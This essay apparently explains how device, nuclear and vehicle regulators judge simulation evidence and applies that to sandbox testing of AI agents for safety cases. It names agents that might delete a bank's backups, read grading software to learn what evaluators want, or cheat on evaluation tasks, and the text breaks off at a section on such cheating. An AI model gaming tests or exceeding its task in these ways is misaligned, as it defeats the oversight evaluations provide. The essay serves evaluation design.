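# How regulators have accepted simulation evidence, and what that means for AI safety cases

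## Simulation, sandboxes and safety cases: the basic terms

Regulators normally want a product tested before they let anyone sell or run it. But some tests can't be run because they would cost too much or cause the harm the regulator wants to prevent. In those cases a regulator may accept a simulation, which is a computed or staged stand-in for the real system, used to predict what it would do. Nuclear regulators have accepted simulations in such cases for more than fifty years. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem when they want to know whether a new system would do damage.

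If a main pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water flashes to steam and rushes out, and the fuel heats up within seconds. Emergency tanks and pumps must then get cold water into the core before the metal tubes around the fuel fail. No one will break a main pipe in a working power station to test this. Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, called a full-scale trial "impractical" and explained that the manufacturer and the government instead calculate the accident, compare the calculated cooling with the licensing criteria, and send a plant that falls short back for redesign. Leeper was an insider who ran a company that did much of the experimental work behind those calculations. The experiments ranged from a small Plexiglas rig, with air blowing upwards in place of steam, to a 55-megawatt test reactor then nearing completion. Engineers had to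 rely on calculation to extend the results to a full-size plant.

An AI agent is a program (today usually a language model connected to tools) that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A bank might want to know whether an agent told to free up disk space would wipe the backups. The bank will not allow this test on its real servers, so the developer builds fake servers and worthless files, cuts them off from the outside world, and watches what the agent does there.

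### The regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. The FDA's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) advises manufacturers on how to justify a simulation. The advice is not binding, and it covers only simulations built from physics or known mechanisms, not those produced by machine learning.

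The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in Leeper's day. The NRC's *Computer Codes* lists the programs its own staff use to simulate accidents. The staff use these partly to check plant operators' programs and calculations.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Signatories to a 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations* explains. In June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

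### One braking car

How far does an automated car travel between the moment it detects an obstacle and the moment it stands still? A very simple simulation consists of one formula:

d = v·t + v² / (2·μ·g)

Here d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a grip of 0.7, the stopping distance is 21 metres. All the figures in this example are invented.

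The formula also meets a legal definition of simulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines simulation as "the imitation of the operation of a real-world process or system over time". In practice, driving simulations link many such pieces that represent the sensors, the brakes, the road and the other traffic. A toolchain is the linked set of programs, models and data that produces a virtual test.

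Verification means checking that the software does what its specification or equations say. A programmer who forgets to convert kilometres per hour into metres per second gets a stopping distance of 207 metres instead of 21, and a single hand calculation would reveal the mistake. Smaller errors are harder to notice. A program that moves the car forward in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, overstates the distance by about 0.7 metres. Engineers can find both errors without testing a car.

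They do need a car to replace the guess of 0.7 for the grip. Suppose they make a series of stops from 50 km/h on a dry track and measure 22 metres on average. They lower μ to 0.65, and the formula now returns 22 metres as well. That is calibration: adjusting a simulation's parameters to fit data. The agreement is worth little as evidence, since the engineers forced it. (Forecasters use the same word for something else, the agreement of predicted with observed rates. "Rate calibration" keeps the two apart.)

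Validation means comparing the simulation's predictions with real measurements that nobody used to build or fit it. The engineers go back to the track and brake from 80 km/h. The calibrated formula predicts 50 metres, but the car takes 54 to stop. Perhaps the brakes lose force as they heat up, an effect the formula leaves out.

Whether a four-metre error is acceptable depends on what the simulation is for. The error at 80 km/h may not matter for a shuttle that never exceeds 50 km/h, but on a fast road four metres can determine whether a vehicle stops in time. Regulators therefore assess credibility, meaning justified trust in a simulation's predictions, for one stated use at a time. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a WP.29 rule on driver-assistance systems, allows virtual testing where the manufacturer has shown the tools' "fitness for the intended purpose". Both this regulation and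 the European Commission's count the training and experience of the people who run the simulation as part of its credibility, because someone who does not know a tool's limits may use it outside them.

Older documents use some of these words differently. When Leeper wrote in 1973 that experiments had to verify the reactor programs, he meant comparison with measurements, which regulators now call validation.

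### Sandboxes

The bank's fake servers form a sandbox, an isolated test environment in which an AI system acts on simulated or walled-off tools, files and networks. While the reactor engineer simulates the reactor itself, the AI developer runs the real agent and simulates its surroundings. This is closer to what car engineers call hardware-in-the-loop testing, where a vehicle's final control unit, running its final software, receives signals from a simulated road. The developer doesn't need equations for the agent, which nobody would know how to write. But the surroundings still have to resemble a real bank in every respect that affects what the agent does, and the developer may not know which respects those are.

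The word "sandbox" comes from computer security, where a sandbox limits what an untrusted program can touch. That older meaning causes some confusion, because containing an agent is different from predicting how it will behave outside. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but other safety claims need their own evidence. It gives the hypothetical case of a robot controller that passes a large simulated test suite, then makes unsafe contact on a real robot because the simulation had idealised how the gripper yields under pressure. The simulation's prediction was wrong even though nothing had escaped from the sandbox.

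A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a product on limited terms, supervised by an authority. The European Union's AI Act provides for such sandboxes, which need not involve any simulation. Singh and colleagues note that a sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, but cannot by itself provide technical validation.

A run in a technical sandbox leaves a long record of commands and messages. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed program or another language model, then decides whether the record contains the behaviour being tested for. Developers report many of these results in a system card, a document they publish with a new AI model to describe its tests, known risks and safeguards. "Model" here means the trained AI system, whereas engineers in the older industries use the word for the simulation itself.

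### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results can't settle that question without such an argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to be convincing, understandable and valid for one particular use of the system in one particular setting.

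In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace safety cases to industries such as energy and transport, where companies used to assure safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether the whole plant was safe. In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof, and the system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

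For the braking car, the claim might be that it will not hit a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. The argument is that the car detects the pedestrian at once and stops within 22 metres. The evidence consists of sensor tests, track stops and simulation runs. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Here the scope is a dry road and a speed of no more than 50 km/h, so the manufacturer needs another argument for wet roads.

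A manufacturer that uses simulation runs as evidence must argue separately that the simulation is credible for the question at hand, using verification, calibration and validation results. Most of what regulators have written about simulation concerns how to make that argument. The new WP.29 rules cover both the simulation's credibility and the safety case. They set criteria for virtual tools. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written while the text was still a draft, reported that they also call for a documented safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.

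AI developers began with a simpler kind of safety case, based on inability, which argues that the system could not do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. AISI likewise held that the models of 2024 lacked the abilities that certain severe risks require, so capability tests were enough. The argument no longer holds once a system has those abilities. Buhl and colleagues write that a developer then has to show either that the safeguards work or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

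The second of these is a claim about what an AI system would do when it has a real chance to do harm, and direct evidence for it is hard to get. Mathematical proof would be better, but AISI observed that most leading developers did not use proof-based methods and that these might not scale to the largest models. Records of real use exist only after release, so they can't inform the decision to release. That leaves behaviour in a sandbox, where the agent can delete backups without causing real harm. Even in the older industries, critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, and any flaw in a sandbox weakens a safety case that relies on it.

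### Adding to real tests, reducing them, replacing them

How much harm a bad simulation can do depends on its role in the approval. The least risky role is to supplement real tests. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a set of FDA training slides, gives the example of a device that must not crack under repeated load. The manufacturer combines calculated predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate how far the device is from breaking under the worst load the manufacturer expects. If the calculation is badly off, the physical tests have a good chance of exposing the error before the device is approved.

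Simulation can also reduce the number of real tests. The car's engineers might compute the stopping distance for a thousand combinations of speed, load and tyre wear, then drive only the twenty with the longest predicted stops. Approval of automated vehicles comes closest to this role, since manufacturers have to combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads, and no track could reproduce every traffic situation. However, the engineers selected the twenty stops using the simulation's own predictions. If its formula ignores hot brakes, it may rank the wrong stops as the worst, and the engineers would then drive twenty harmless cases and find no problem.

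In the reactor accident, simulation replaces the full-scale test. Tests on smaller rigs can expose errors in parts of the calculation, but an error that appears only at full size would go unnoticed until a real pipe broke. The same simulation technique can have more than one role. Pathmanathan lists trials in which a manufacturer tries a device on a "virtual cohort" of simulated patients. Such a trial could accompany a clinical trial, reduce its size or replace it, and each of these roles carries a heavier burden of proof than the one before.

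The role of sandbox results also varies for AI agents. For everyday faults, such as a chatbot inventing a reference, a developer can compare its test results with large numbers of real conversations with earlier models. For an agent that might wipe a bank's backups, the developer will have few or no real cases, so the sandbox replaces the real test, much as the calculation does for the reactor.

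## Context of use: how the FDA sets the amount of proof a model needs

The braking formula was good enough for a slow shuttle but not for a car on a fast road. Medical device engineers state this kind of limit when they judge a model. For example, *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* rates a simulation of wear in artificial knees as credible for low-to-medium-risk uses, but only when the tests and the simulation run in one particular mode.

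Those engineers followed rules from two documents. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for verification and validation, in 2018, and the FDA based its November 2023 device guidance on it. According to the guidance, manufacturers often submitted simulations without a clear reason to trust them for their context of use, meaning the exact question a simulation is used to answer and the role of that answer in the decision.

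The FDA also wanted its guidance to be broader than the V&V 40 standard. Pathmanathan, the FDA scientist who presented the guidance to manufacturers in January 2024, explained that V&V 40 tacitly assumes engineers will check a simulation against a controlled laboratory experiment. That works for a metal implant that heats up inside an MRI scanner, because a laboratory can measure the heating on a test rig, even though measuring the damage in a patient would be very difficult. There may be no such experiment for a simulated patient.

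### From a question to a risk grade

A manufacturer starts by stating the question of interest. It has to be about the device or the patient, not the simulation, and more specific than "Is the device safe?" In Pathmanathan's fatigue example, the question is whether the implant will resist fracture under the worst expected load.

Next the manufacturer describes the context of use: what the engineers simulate, which outputs they will use, and what other evidence, such as bench tests or clinical data, will help answer the question. This other evidence determines half of the risk grade.

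Model risk combines judgements of model influence, which is the weight of the simulation relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer to the question. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (Aycock, Battisti and colleagues, 2024) gives sample scales for both. Influence runs from "none", where the simulation has no direct effect on the decision, through "medium", where it counts as much as the other evidence, to "high", where there is no other evidence. Consequence depends on the severity of the harm, from a minor injury that needs no treatment to sudden death, and on its probability, from under 0.01% to 10% or more. The manufacturer then reads the model risk off a grid of influence against consequence.

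The risk grade only sets how much proof the manufacturer must provide, not how good the simulation is. When a listener at the webinar asked whether the risk step assesses the model's robustness or the damage if the model goes wrong, Pathmanathan confirmed that it assesses the damage. An excellent simulation and a careless one therefore get the same grade if they play the same part in answering the same question.

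### Setting the goals before seeing the results

*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes how V&V 40 divides the proof a model needs into 23 credibility factors. These include software quality, the size of the numerical error, the number of physical samples, and the relevance of the validation tests to the real use. For each factor, the manufacturer sets out levels of effort and picks one that suits the risk. For the number of test samples, the levels in Pathmanathan's slides are (a) a single sample, (b) several, but too few for statistics, and (c) a statistically relevant number. Level (b) would suit a medium-risk simulation. When the risk falls between two levels, the FDA's default is the higher one, though a manufacturer may argue for any level.

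The manufacturer picks the levels before it runs the tests. Otherwise it could measure an error of 8% and then set the limit at 10%. It also explains in advance why the planned evidence will be enough if the results come out as expected. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer send it the whole plan for comment at this point, through a procedure called a Q-Submission.

After the tests, the manufacturer assesses adequacy a second time, using the actual results. It considers whether the tests covered every relevant feature of the simulation and how close the predictions come to the safety limit. If it missed some of its goals, it may still argue that the results suffice. The last of the guidance's nine steps is to write a credibility report.

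Brent Craven, an FDA adviser who took questions after Pathmanathan's talk, said that even V&V 40 doesn't prescribe a way to score a model's final credibility. Whether the evidence is enough is a matter of justification, which Craven called "somewhat subjective sometimes".

### Eight kinds of evidence

The FDA sorts credibility evidence into eight categories. Pathmanathan called them a communication tool, not a ranking, but some provide stronger evidence than others. The last column below is an assessment of whether each kind of evidence would have been unfavorable if the simulation were wrong about the real world.

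| Category | What the manufacturer shows | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | The software solves its equations correctly | Necessary, but silent on whether they are the right equations |
| 2. Model calibration | The simulation fits data after engineers tuned it to them | Weak, since the tuning forces much of the agreement |
| 3. Bench test validation | Predictions match independent laboratory measurements | Strong if the laboratory test resembles the real use |
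| 4. In vivo validation | Predictions match measurements in individual animals or patients | Strong, but good data are scarce |
| 5. Population-based validation | A group of simulated patients matches the statistics of a real group | Moderate, since errors can cancel out |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | The simulation reproduces a known effect that nobody built into it | Suggestive, but often about a different quantity from the one in question |
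| 7. Model plausibility | The equations, assumptions and inputs are scientifically reasonable | Weak alone, since reasonable assumptions can still give wrong predictions |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty, in the runs made for the actual use | Numerical errors and uncertain inputs have a small or known effect | Necessary, but involves no comparison with reality |

Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that, in population-based validation, a simulation with many parts can give the "right answer for the wrong reason", so they want manufacturers to validate the parts as well.

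The FDA recommends that every submission cover code verification, numerical error, and either validation or "other evidence" that the simulation can reproduce real-world behaviour. "Other evidence" is broad enough to include calibration, emergent behaviour and plausibility, so a manufacturer could in principle follow the recommendation without one independent comparison with reality. This may be reasonable for a low-risk use, but it is hard to see how the manufacturer could write a convincing adequacy assessment for a high-risk use without such a comparison.

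### One rib plate in two roles

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the V&V 40 procedure to one simulation for two uses. Surgeons fix a titanium plate across a broken rib while it heals. In the standard laboratory test, engineers lay the plate on two rollers, press down on it with two more, and record its stiffness and the force at which it bends permanently. Park and Lee simulated this test for a flat plate with eight holes. The two uses differed only in the role of the simulation, and Park and Lee set the decision consequence at medium for both because a patient whose plate fails may need another operation.

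In the example where simulation supplements physical testing, a manufacturer wants to add plates pre-curved to fit the rib. Park and Lee bent ten of these plates in the laboratory and simulated the same tests. Because a regulator would rely mainly on the physical results, Park and Lee rated the model influence medium. At this level of risk, V&V 40 limits the difference between prediction and measurement to 10% and does not require engineers to estimate the uncertainty in either. The largest difference was 7%, so the simulation passed.

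In the stand-alone role, the manufacturer wants to sell longer flat plates, with ten or twelve holes, without bend-testing any of them. The simulation's influence is now high, and the error limit tightens to 5%. The engineers also have to estimate the uncertainty in both the simulation and the measurements and include it in the comparison. They have no measurements of the longer plates, so the proof has to come from the eight-hole plate, for which Park and Lee had four usable tests after a fifth specimen slipped. The predicted stiffness was 58.9 newtons per millimetre and the measured stiffness was 57.7. The largest error across all five outputs was 4.7%. The simulation then predicted that the extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%.

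The 7% error on the curved plates would have failed the 5% limit. It would do little harm in the supplementary role, because the manufacturer would also have ten real measurements. An error of the same size on the twelve-hole plate would go unnoticed.

The stand-alone case is also weaker than a 4.7% error suggests. Park and Lee didn't know the friction between plate and rollers, so they tried six values, kept the one they judged closest to the test results, and then counted the agreement with those same results as validation. By the definitions used here, that is partly calibration. The choice of value matters little if the limit is 10%, because five of the six keep the simulated flat plate within 10% of the measurements. Only two keep it within 5%, so meeting that limit depended on using the test results to choose the value.

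For two of the five outputs, the error was also larger than the estimated uncertainty could explain. The worse error, in the force needed to push the plate down by 10 millimetres, was more than twice that uncertainty. Park and Lee attributed it to a simplified description of how titanium hardens as it bends, and accepted the result because the error was still under 5%. They had also chosen low levels for the number of samples and test conditions, moderating their goals "in proportion to the available evidence". The risk should instead determine how much evidence the engineers collect.

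Park and Lee conclude that someone would have to bend real ten- and twelve-hole plates before the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence for a regulator, even though the simulation was supposed to replace those tests.

At Pathmanathan's webinar, a listener asked whether a manufacturer could win approval for a device in the FDA's highest risk class on simulation alone if clinical testing were impractical. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, answered "in theory, absolutely", but called it "a hard road to travel" and thought a mixture of clinical and simulated data would be easier.

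### Machine learning and drugs

The 2023 guidance excludes standalone machine learning. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed had wanted the FDA to consider simulations by context rather than by type of model, but the FDA kept the exclusion. For simulations that combine machine learning with physics, Pathmanathan advised manufacturers to separate the two as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physics, and talk to the FDA early about the rest.

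For drugs, the FDA has drafted separate advice. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) concerns AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would follow seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the risk of the AI model.
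4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its use.

Risk again combines influence and consequence, according to the summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society. The draft adds material on problems typical of machine learning. Training data vary in quality, the uncertainty of an output is hard to quantify, and a model's performance can change over time as new data diverge from its training data. A company therefore has to maintain the model after the initial assessment. The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and had apparently not finalised it by late September 2026, when IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, still listed it as a draft.

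The equivalent international guideline, M15, is final. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules. M15 covers model-informed drug development, in which companies use mathematical and statistical models to predict a drug's effects. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development*, reported that the ICH adopted it on 29 January 2026 and that regulators could now implement it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its own version in February. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) records final adoption by the agency's human medicines committee on 23 January.

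The ICH training module *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) describes a drug approved for dosing by body weight, for which the company also wants approval of a fixed dose. The risk assessment is much the same as for a rib plate. CMAC's *Stage 3*, a guide from a British research centre, cites both M15 and V&V 40 for the same rule, that influence and consequence together determine how credible a model needs to be.

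None of these documents covers a sandbox test of an AI agent. The device guidance excludes the agent and any language model that grades its behaviour. The drug draft covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug, but in a sandbox the AI model is the product under test. An AI developer can still use the procedure.

### Two claims about a sandbox

The question of interest for the bank's agent is whether it will delete the backups. If the developer wrongly concludes that it won't, the bank may lose them. That consequence is the same whatever evidence the developer used.

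The developer might claim that sandbox tests are one of several safeguards. Perhaps the bank's servers block every deletion until a staff member approves it, and engineers have tested this control on the real servers. The sandbox then has low or medium influence. Proportionate proof might be runs on several different fake servers, a manual check of a sample of the grader's verdicts, and a list of differences between the sandbox and the bank.

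Adding more safeguards does not by itself lower the sandbox's influence, however. If engineers tested the lock only in the same sandbox, any flaw in the sandbox undermines both pieces of evidence. If staff approve every request without reading it, the lock adds almost nothing. To check, the developer can ask whether the release would still be justified if the sandbox results were worthless. If it wouldn't, the sandbox has high influence, even if the developer rated it lower in the system card.

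The developer might instead claim that the sandbox tests are the reason it is releasing the agent, which puts their influence at its maximum. Following the rib plate example, it would decide in advance how far sandbox behaviour may differ from real behaviour, estimate the uncertainty in both, and show that the difference stays within the limit. Without real cases of deleted backups, the developer is in the same position as the manufacturer of the twelve-hole plate. It could validate the sandbox on more common and less harmful mistakes, but would then have to argue that the result applies to backups too. It may be easier to reduce the sandbox's influence by adding independent evidence, or to reduce the consequence by keeping a copy of the backups where the agent can't reach it.

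### Choosing a convenient context

The applicant writes the question, describes the context of use and proposes the risk grade. To save work, an applicant could therefore call a decisive simulation "supplementary" and aim for the 10% limit instead of the 5% one.

The FDA anticipated part of this problem. In a passage that Aycock and colleagues quote, it tells manufacturers to judge the decision consequence from the question of interest, "irrespective of how modeling is used", so giving the simulation a smaller role doesn't make a fracture count as less serious. A manufacturer can lower the model's influence, but it can only do so honestly by bringing other evidence, which the regulator wants anyway. A narrow context of use also supports only narrow claims. Park and Lee limit theirs to titanium rib plates of similar shape in one type of bending test, so a manufacturer could not cite their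 results for a steel plate or a twisting load. And a manufacturer that makes a Q-Submission shows FDA staff its question, context and grade before it has any results to defend.

These replies don't cover the choice of question. The manufacturer of the rib plate could ask whether a longer plate performs as well in the standard bending test, or whether it will hold a rib together while the patient coughs. Park and Lee chose the bending test, and the test's design largely determines the answer. The standard sets the distance between the rollers by the holes between them, so the extra holes only lengthen the ends of the plate, where the test puts no load.

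A reviewer who knows the device could object that this question is too easy. The safeguard depends on such a reviewer, because the grades are judgements and Q-Submissions are optional. Device manufacturers have to convince the FDA before they can sell. An AI developer that decides for itself whether to release a model has no such reviewer unless it gives someone outside the company the power to reject its question.

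## Verification: showing that the software does what it is meant to do

Engineers verify a simulation by checking first that the software solves its equations correctly (code verification), then that the numerical error in a particular run is small enough for the decision that depends on it (calculation verification). Both checks should come before any comparison with measurements, because otherwise engineers can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the equations or the program.

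### Checking the code against a known answer

The most direct way to test a program is to run it on a problem whose exact answer the engineers already know. For the braking car, the formula gives a stopping distance of 20.990 metres from 50 km/h. The engineers can compare this with the result from the program that moves the car forward in short time steps, which they need for effects the formula can't handle. The program overstates the distance because it uses the speed at the start of each step for the whole step, but shorter steps reduce the error.

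| Time step (seconds) | Computed distance (metres) | Error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.690 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 21.339 | 0.349 |
| 0.025 | 21.164 | 0.174 |

Halving the step halves the error. Engineers express this as the observed order of convergence, p, which they calculate from the errors at two step sizes:

p = log(0.700 / 0.349) / log 2 = 1.0

The theoretical order of this method is 1, so the program passes. If the engineers had meant to program a second-order method, halving the step should have cut the error to a quarter. An observed order of 1 would then point to a coding mistake, even though every distance in the table looks plausible.

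The same test works for spatial resolution. Engineers simulate an implant or a reactor by dividing it into small cells, which together form a mesh. They then make the cells smaller and check that the error shrinks at the predicted rate.

Most useful simulations have no known exact answer, but engineers can manufacture one. Suppose they add air resistance to the braking car, so that the speed v changes according to

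dv/dt = −μ·g − k·v²

where k sets the strength of the air resistance. (This equation is simple enough to solve by hand, but the method also works for equations that aren't.) The engineers pick any convenient solution, say v = 14 − t². It doesn't have to describe a real car. Putting it into the equation leaves the two sides unequal, and the difference is

s(t) = −2t + μ·g + k·(14 − t²)²

They add s(t) to the right-hand side in the program. The chosen curve, 14 − t², is now the exact solution of the altered equation, so the program's output should approach it at the predicted rate as the steps get shorter. If a programmer had typed v instead of v² in the air resistance term, the output would settle on a different curve. The test covers only the parts of the program that the chosen solution exercises, so engineers need several such solutions to test a large program.

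### Estimating the error of one run

In practice, engineers don't have the exact answer, but they can estimate the error by repeating the run with finer steps. The three distances in the table differ by 0.351 and then by 0.175 metres, so each halving of the step halves the change. If that continues, the remaining changes add up to 0.175 metres. Subtracting this from the last result gives 20.99 metres, which agrees with the formula to the nearest centimetre. The finest run therefore has a numerical error of about 18 centimetres. That wouldn't matter if the pedestrian were 30 metres ahead, but it would if the car had only 10 centimetres to spare.

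A small numerical error doesn't show that the code is correct. The program with the missing unit conversion gives 209.5, 208.3 and 207.7 metres for the same three steps. These results converge at the expected rate, but towards 207 metres instead of 21.

### How the NRC controls reactor codes

The NRC has to trust its own programs as well as those of the companies it licenses. In December 2000 it published quality-assurance procedures for its thermal-hydraulic codes, which are programs that calculate how water, steam and heat move through a reactor. The procedures divide the work into phases. At the end of each phase, people other than the author check the product against the requirements set in the previous phase.

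The NRC's example is a new model of how water escapes through a broken pipe. Reviewers check that the mathematical description suits the flow, then that the software design matches the mathematics, and then that the code matches the design. If a programmer made the changes by hand, an independent reviewer inspects them line by line to check that they do what the programmer intended and nothing else. After the contractor has done these checks, the NRC does its own.

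The NRC counts comparison with theoretical solutions as validation, alongside comparison with experiments. By the definitions used here, the first is verification.

A programmer who corrects a bug must describe its root cause and show that a search has found all similar bugs. The correction also needs a test problem that reproduces the original symptom, and a statement of how the correction might affect the code's validation. NRC staff repeat the test before they accept the correction. If the budget won't pay for all the checks, the project's plan must list the missing ones and the staff must tell management.

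To review the companies' programs, staff use the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a plan for reviewers that does not bind applicants. An applicant submits an evaluation model, which consists of the programs plus the assumptions, input values and procedures for applying them to a particular accident. The applicant should run all its tests on the exact version it submitted, called the frozen version, because the NRC says even a small change can have unexpected effects on the results. If the applicant tested an earlier version, it has to justify that case by case.

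The documentation has to let a qualified engineer understand the model without asking the person who wrote it. It includes a theory manual, with the equations, the simplifications and the conditions under which each part is valid, and a user manual that lists the settings to use for each accident. The program should stop with an error message when an input is missing or outside the acceptable range. If it doesn't, a second person has to check the inputs.

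Reviewers also look for comparisons between the program's results and exact solutions, where these exist. They check that the program conserves mass, momentum and energy, because a numerical method can lose some of each even when the equations conserve them. The plan counts the choice of cells as a source of uncertainty. Applicants must use the same program settings in their tests as in the accident calculation, so they can't use one set to match an experiment and another to license the plant.

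A prediction can match a measurement even when parts of the calculation are wrong. In an example from the NRC, a program predicted the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, quite well as water refilled the core. But it badly predicted the proportion of steam in the core, which helps determine that temperature. Errors in different parts of the calculation had cancelled out. Reviewers therefore want the applicant to compare every important measurement with its prediction, not just the temperature.

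Staff may also run their own confirmatory calculations to see whether the applicant has overlooked an important effect or understated the uncertainty. This is a stronger check than reading a report, but how much stronger depends on how different the staff's program is from the applicant's. Applicants often build their evaluation models on general-purpose programs such as RELAP5 and TRAC, and the NRC's quality-assurance procedures cover programs with the same names. If both sides use the same program, or different programs with the same faulty equation, they can get the same wrong answer.

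### Errors found after approval

Even a thorough review misses some errors, so a plant operator's duties continue after approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) requires operators who change an approved evaluation model or find an error in it to estimate the effect on the peak cladding temperature. The rule limits that temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

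A change or error is significant if it shifts the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F, or about 28 °C. The operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The operator must report changes and errors with smaller effects at least once a year. If the corrected result exceeds the limit, the operator must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

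Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the threshold also applies to the sum of the absolute values of smaller changes. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 60 °F, although the final result is unchanged. This is sensible because two corrections of that size are a reason to doubt the program even when they offset each other.

Some older fuel programs approved by the NRC contained an error that took years to discover. Uranium dioxide pellets conduct heat less well the longer they have been in a reactor, and these programs left this effect out. They therefore underestimated the temperature of used fuel at the start of an accident, which could also make the calculated cladding temperature too low. Experiments at the Halden test reactor in Norway revealed the effect in the 1990s. The NRC warned operators about the older programs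 in an information notice in 2009 and issued another in 2011 about the consequences for emergency cooling calculations.

Code verification would not have exposed this problem, because it checks whether programs solve their equations correctly, and these equations lacked an effect that only measurements could reveal. The reporting duty still applies because an evaluation model includes its equations and assumptions as well as its software.

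The NRC now wants to review fewer changes to calculation methods itself. At present, an operator that switches to a new method usually needs a licence amendment, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an alternative in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. An operator could get its programme of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis approved for a particular method, then make later changes under that programme without asking first.

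The NRC argues that the current rule discourages operators from adopting better tools, and cites the FDA's 2023 guidance as the most prominent example of a shift away from reviewing models one by one. This slightly overstates the FDA's shift, because the FDA describes a general process but a manufacturer still has to defend each simulation for its own context of use.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC, supported the package at a high level in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It described the new route as one for simulations of low or medium risk. It expected the route to attract established suppliers, which have decades of operating experience and test data, but thought developers of advanced reactors might struggle to use it. The NRC, by contrast, expects the route to be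 particularly useful for those developers, because they could update their methods as new data came in. Both could be right, because developers of new reactors have the most to gain from frequent updates but the least data to show that an update is an improvement.

### What there is to verify in a sandbox

The developer of a sandbox for an AI agent can check that it meets its specification, even though the sandbox has no equations to solve or mesh to refine.

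The task must be possible to complete within the rules. If the developer tells the bank's agent to free up 50 gigabytes but puts only 40 gigabytes of disposable files on the fake server, an agent that leaves the backups alone will fail, and the test will measure how it reacts to an impossible order. The simplest check is for an engineer to complete the task within the rules before any agent tries it.

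The isolation has to work too, which an engineer can check by trying to reach the internet, the host computer and the grading software from inside the sandbox. Isolation prevents harm and also protects the test result, since an agent that can read the grading software may find out what the developer wants to see.

The tools have to respond as specified. If a mistake in the file permissions makes the fake backups impossible to delete, a developer that checks only which files survive will conclude that every agent is safe. An engineer can find such a fault by sending each command by hand and comparing the response with the specification.

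Finally, the grader has to score correctly. The developer can test it on records that people have already judged, and count how often it misses the behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm.

A developer could also apply the idea of a manufactured solution by writing scripted agents. One script would delete the backups, another would free the space properly, and a third would leave the backup files in place but overwrite their contents. The developer knows the right verdict for each script, so a wrong verdict reveals a fault in the tools, the grader or something between them. As with manufactured solutions, the test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to script.

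The closest thing to calculation verification is checking that there are enough runs. An agent that deletes the backups in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of never deleting them in 100 runs. More runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct a faulty grader, much as finer time steps don't correct a missing unit conversion.

None of these checks shows whether the sandbox predicts behaviour in a real bank, which is a matter for validation.

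### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

An AI agent may look for bugs in the simulation software, a problem that doesn't arise when the software simulates water in a reactor. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes how often agents tried to get around the tasks the institute had set them.

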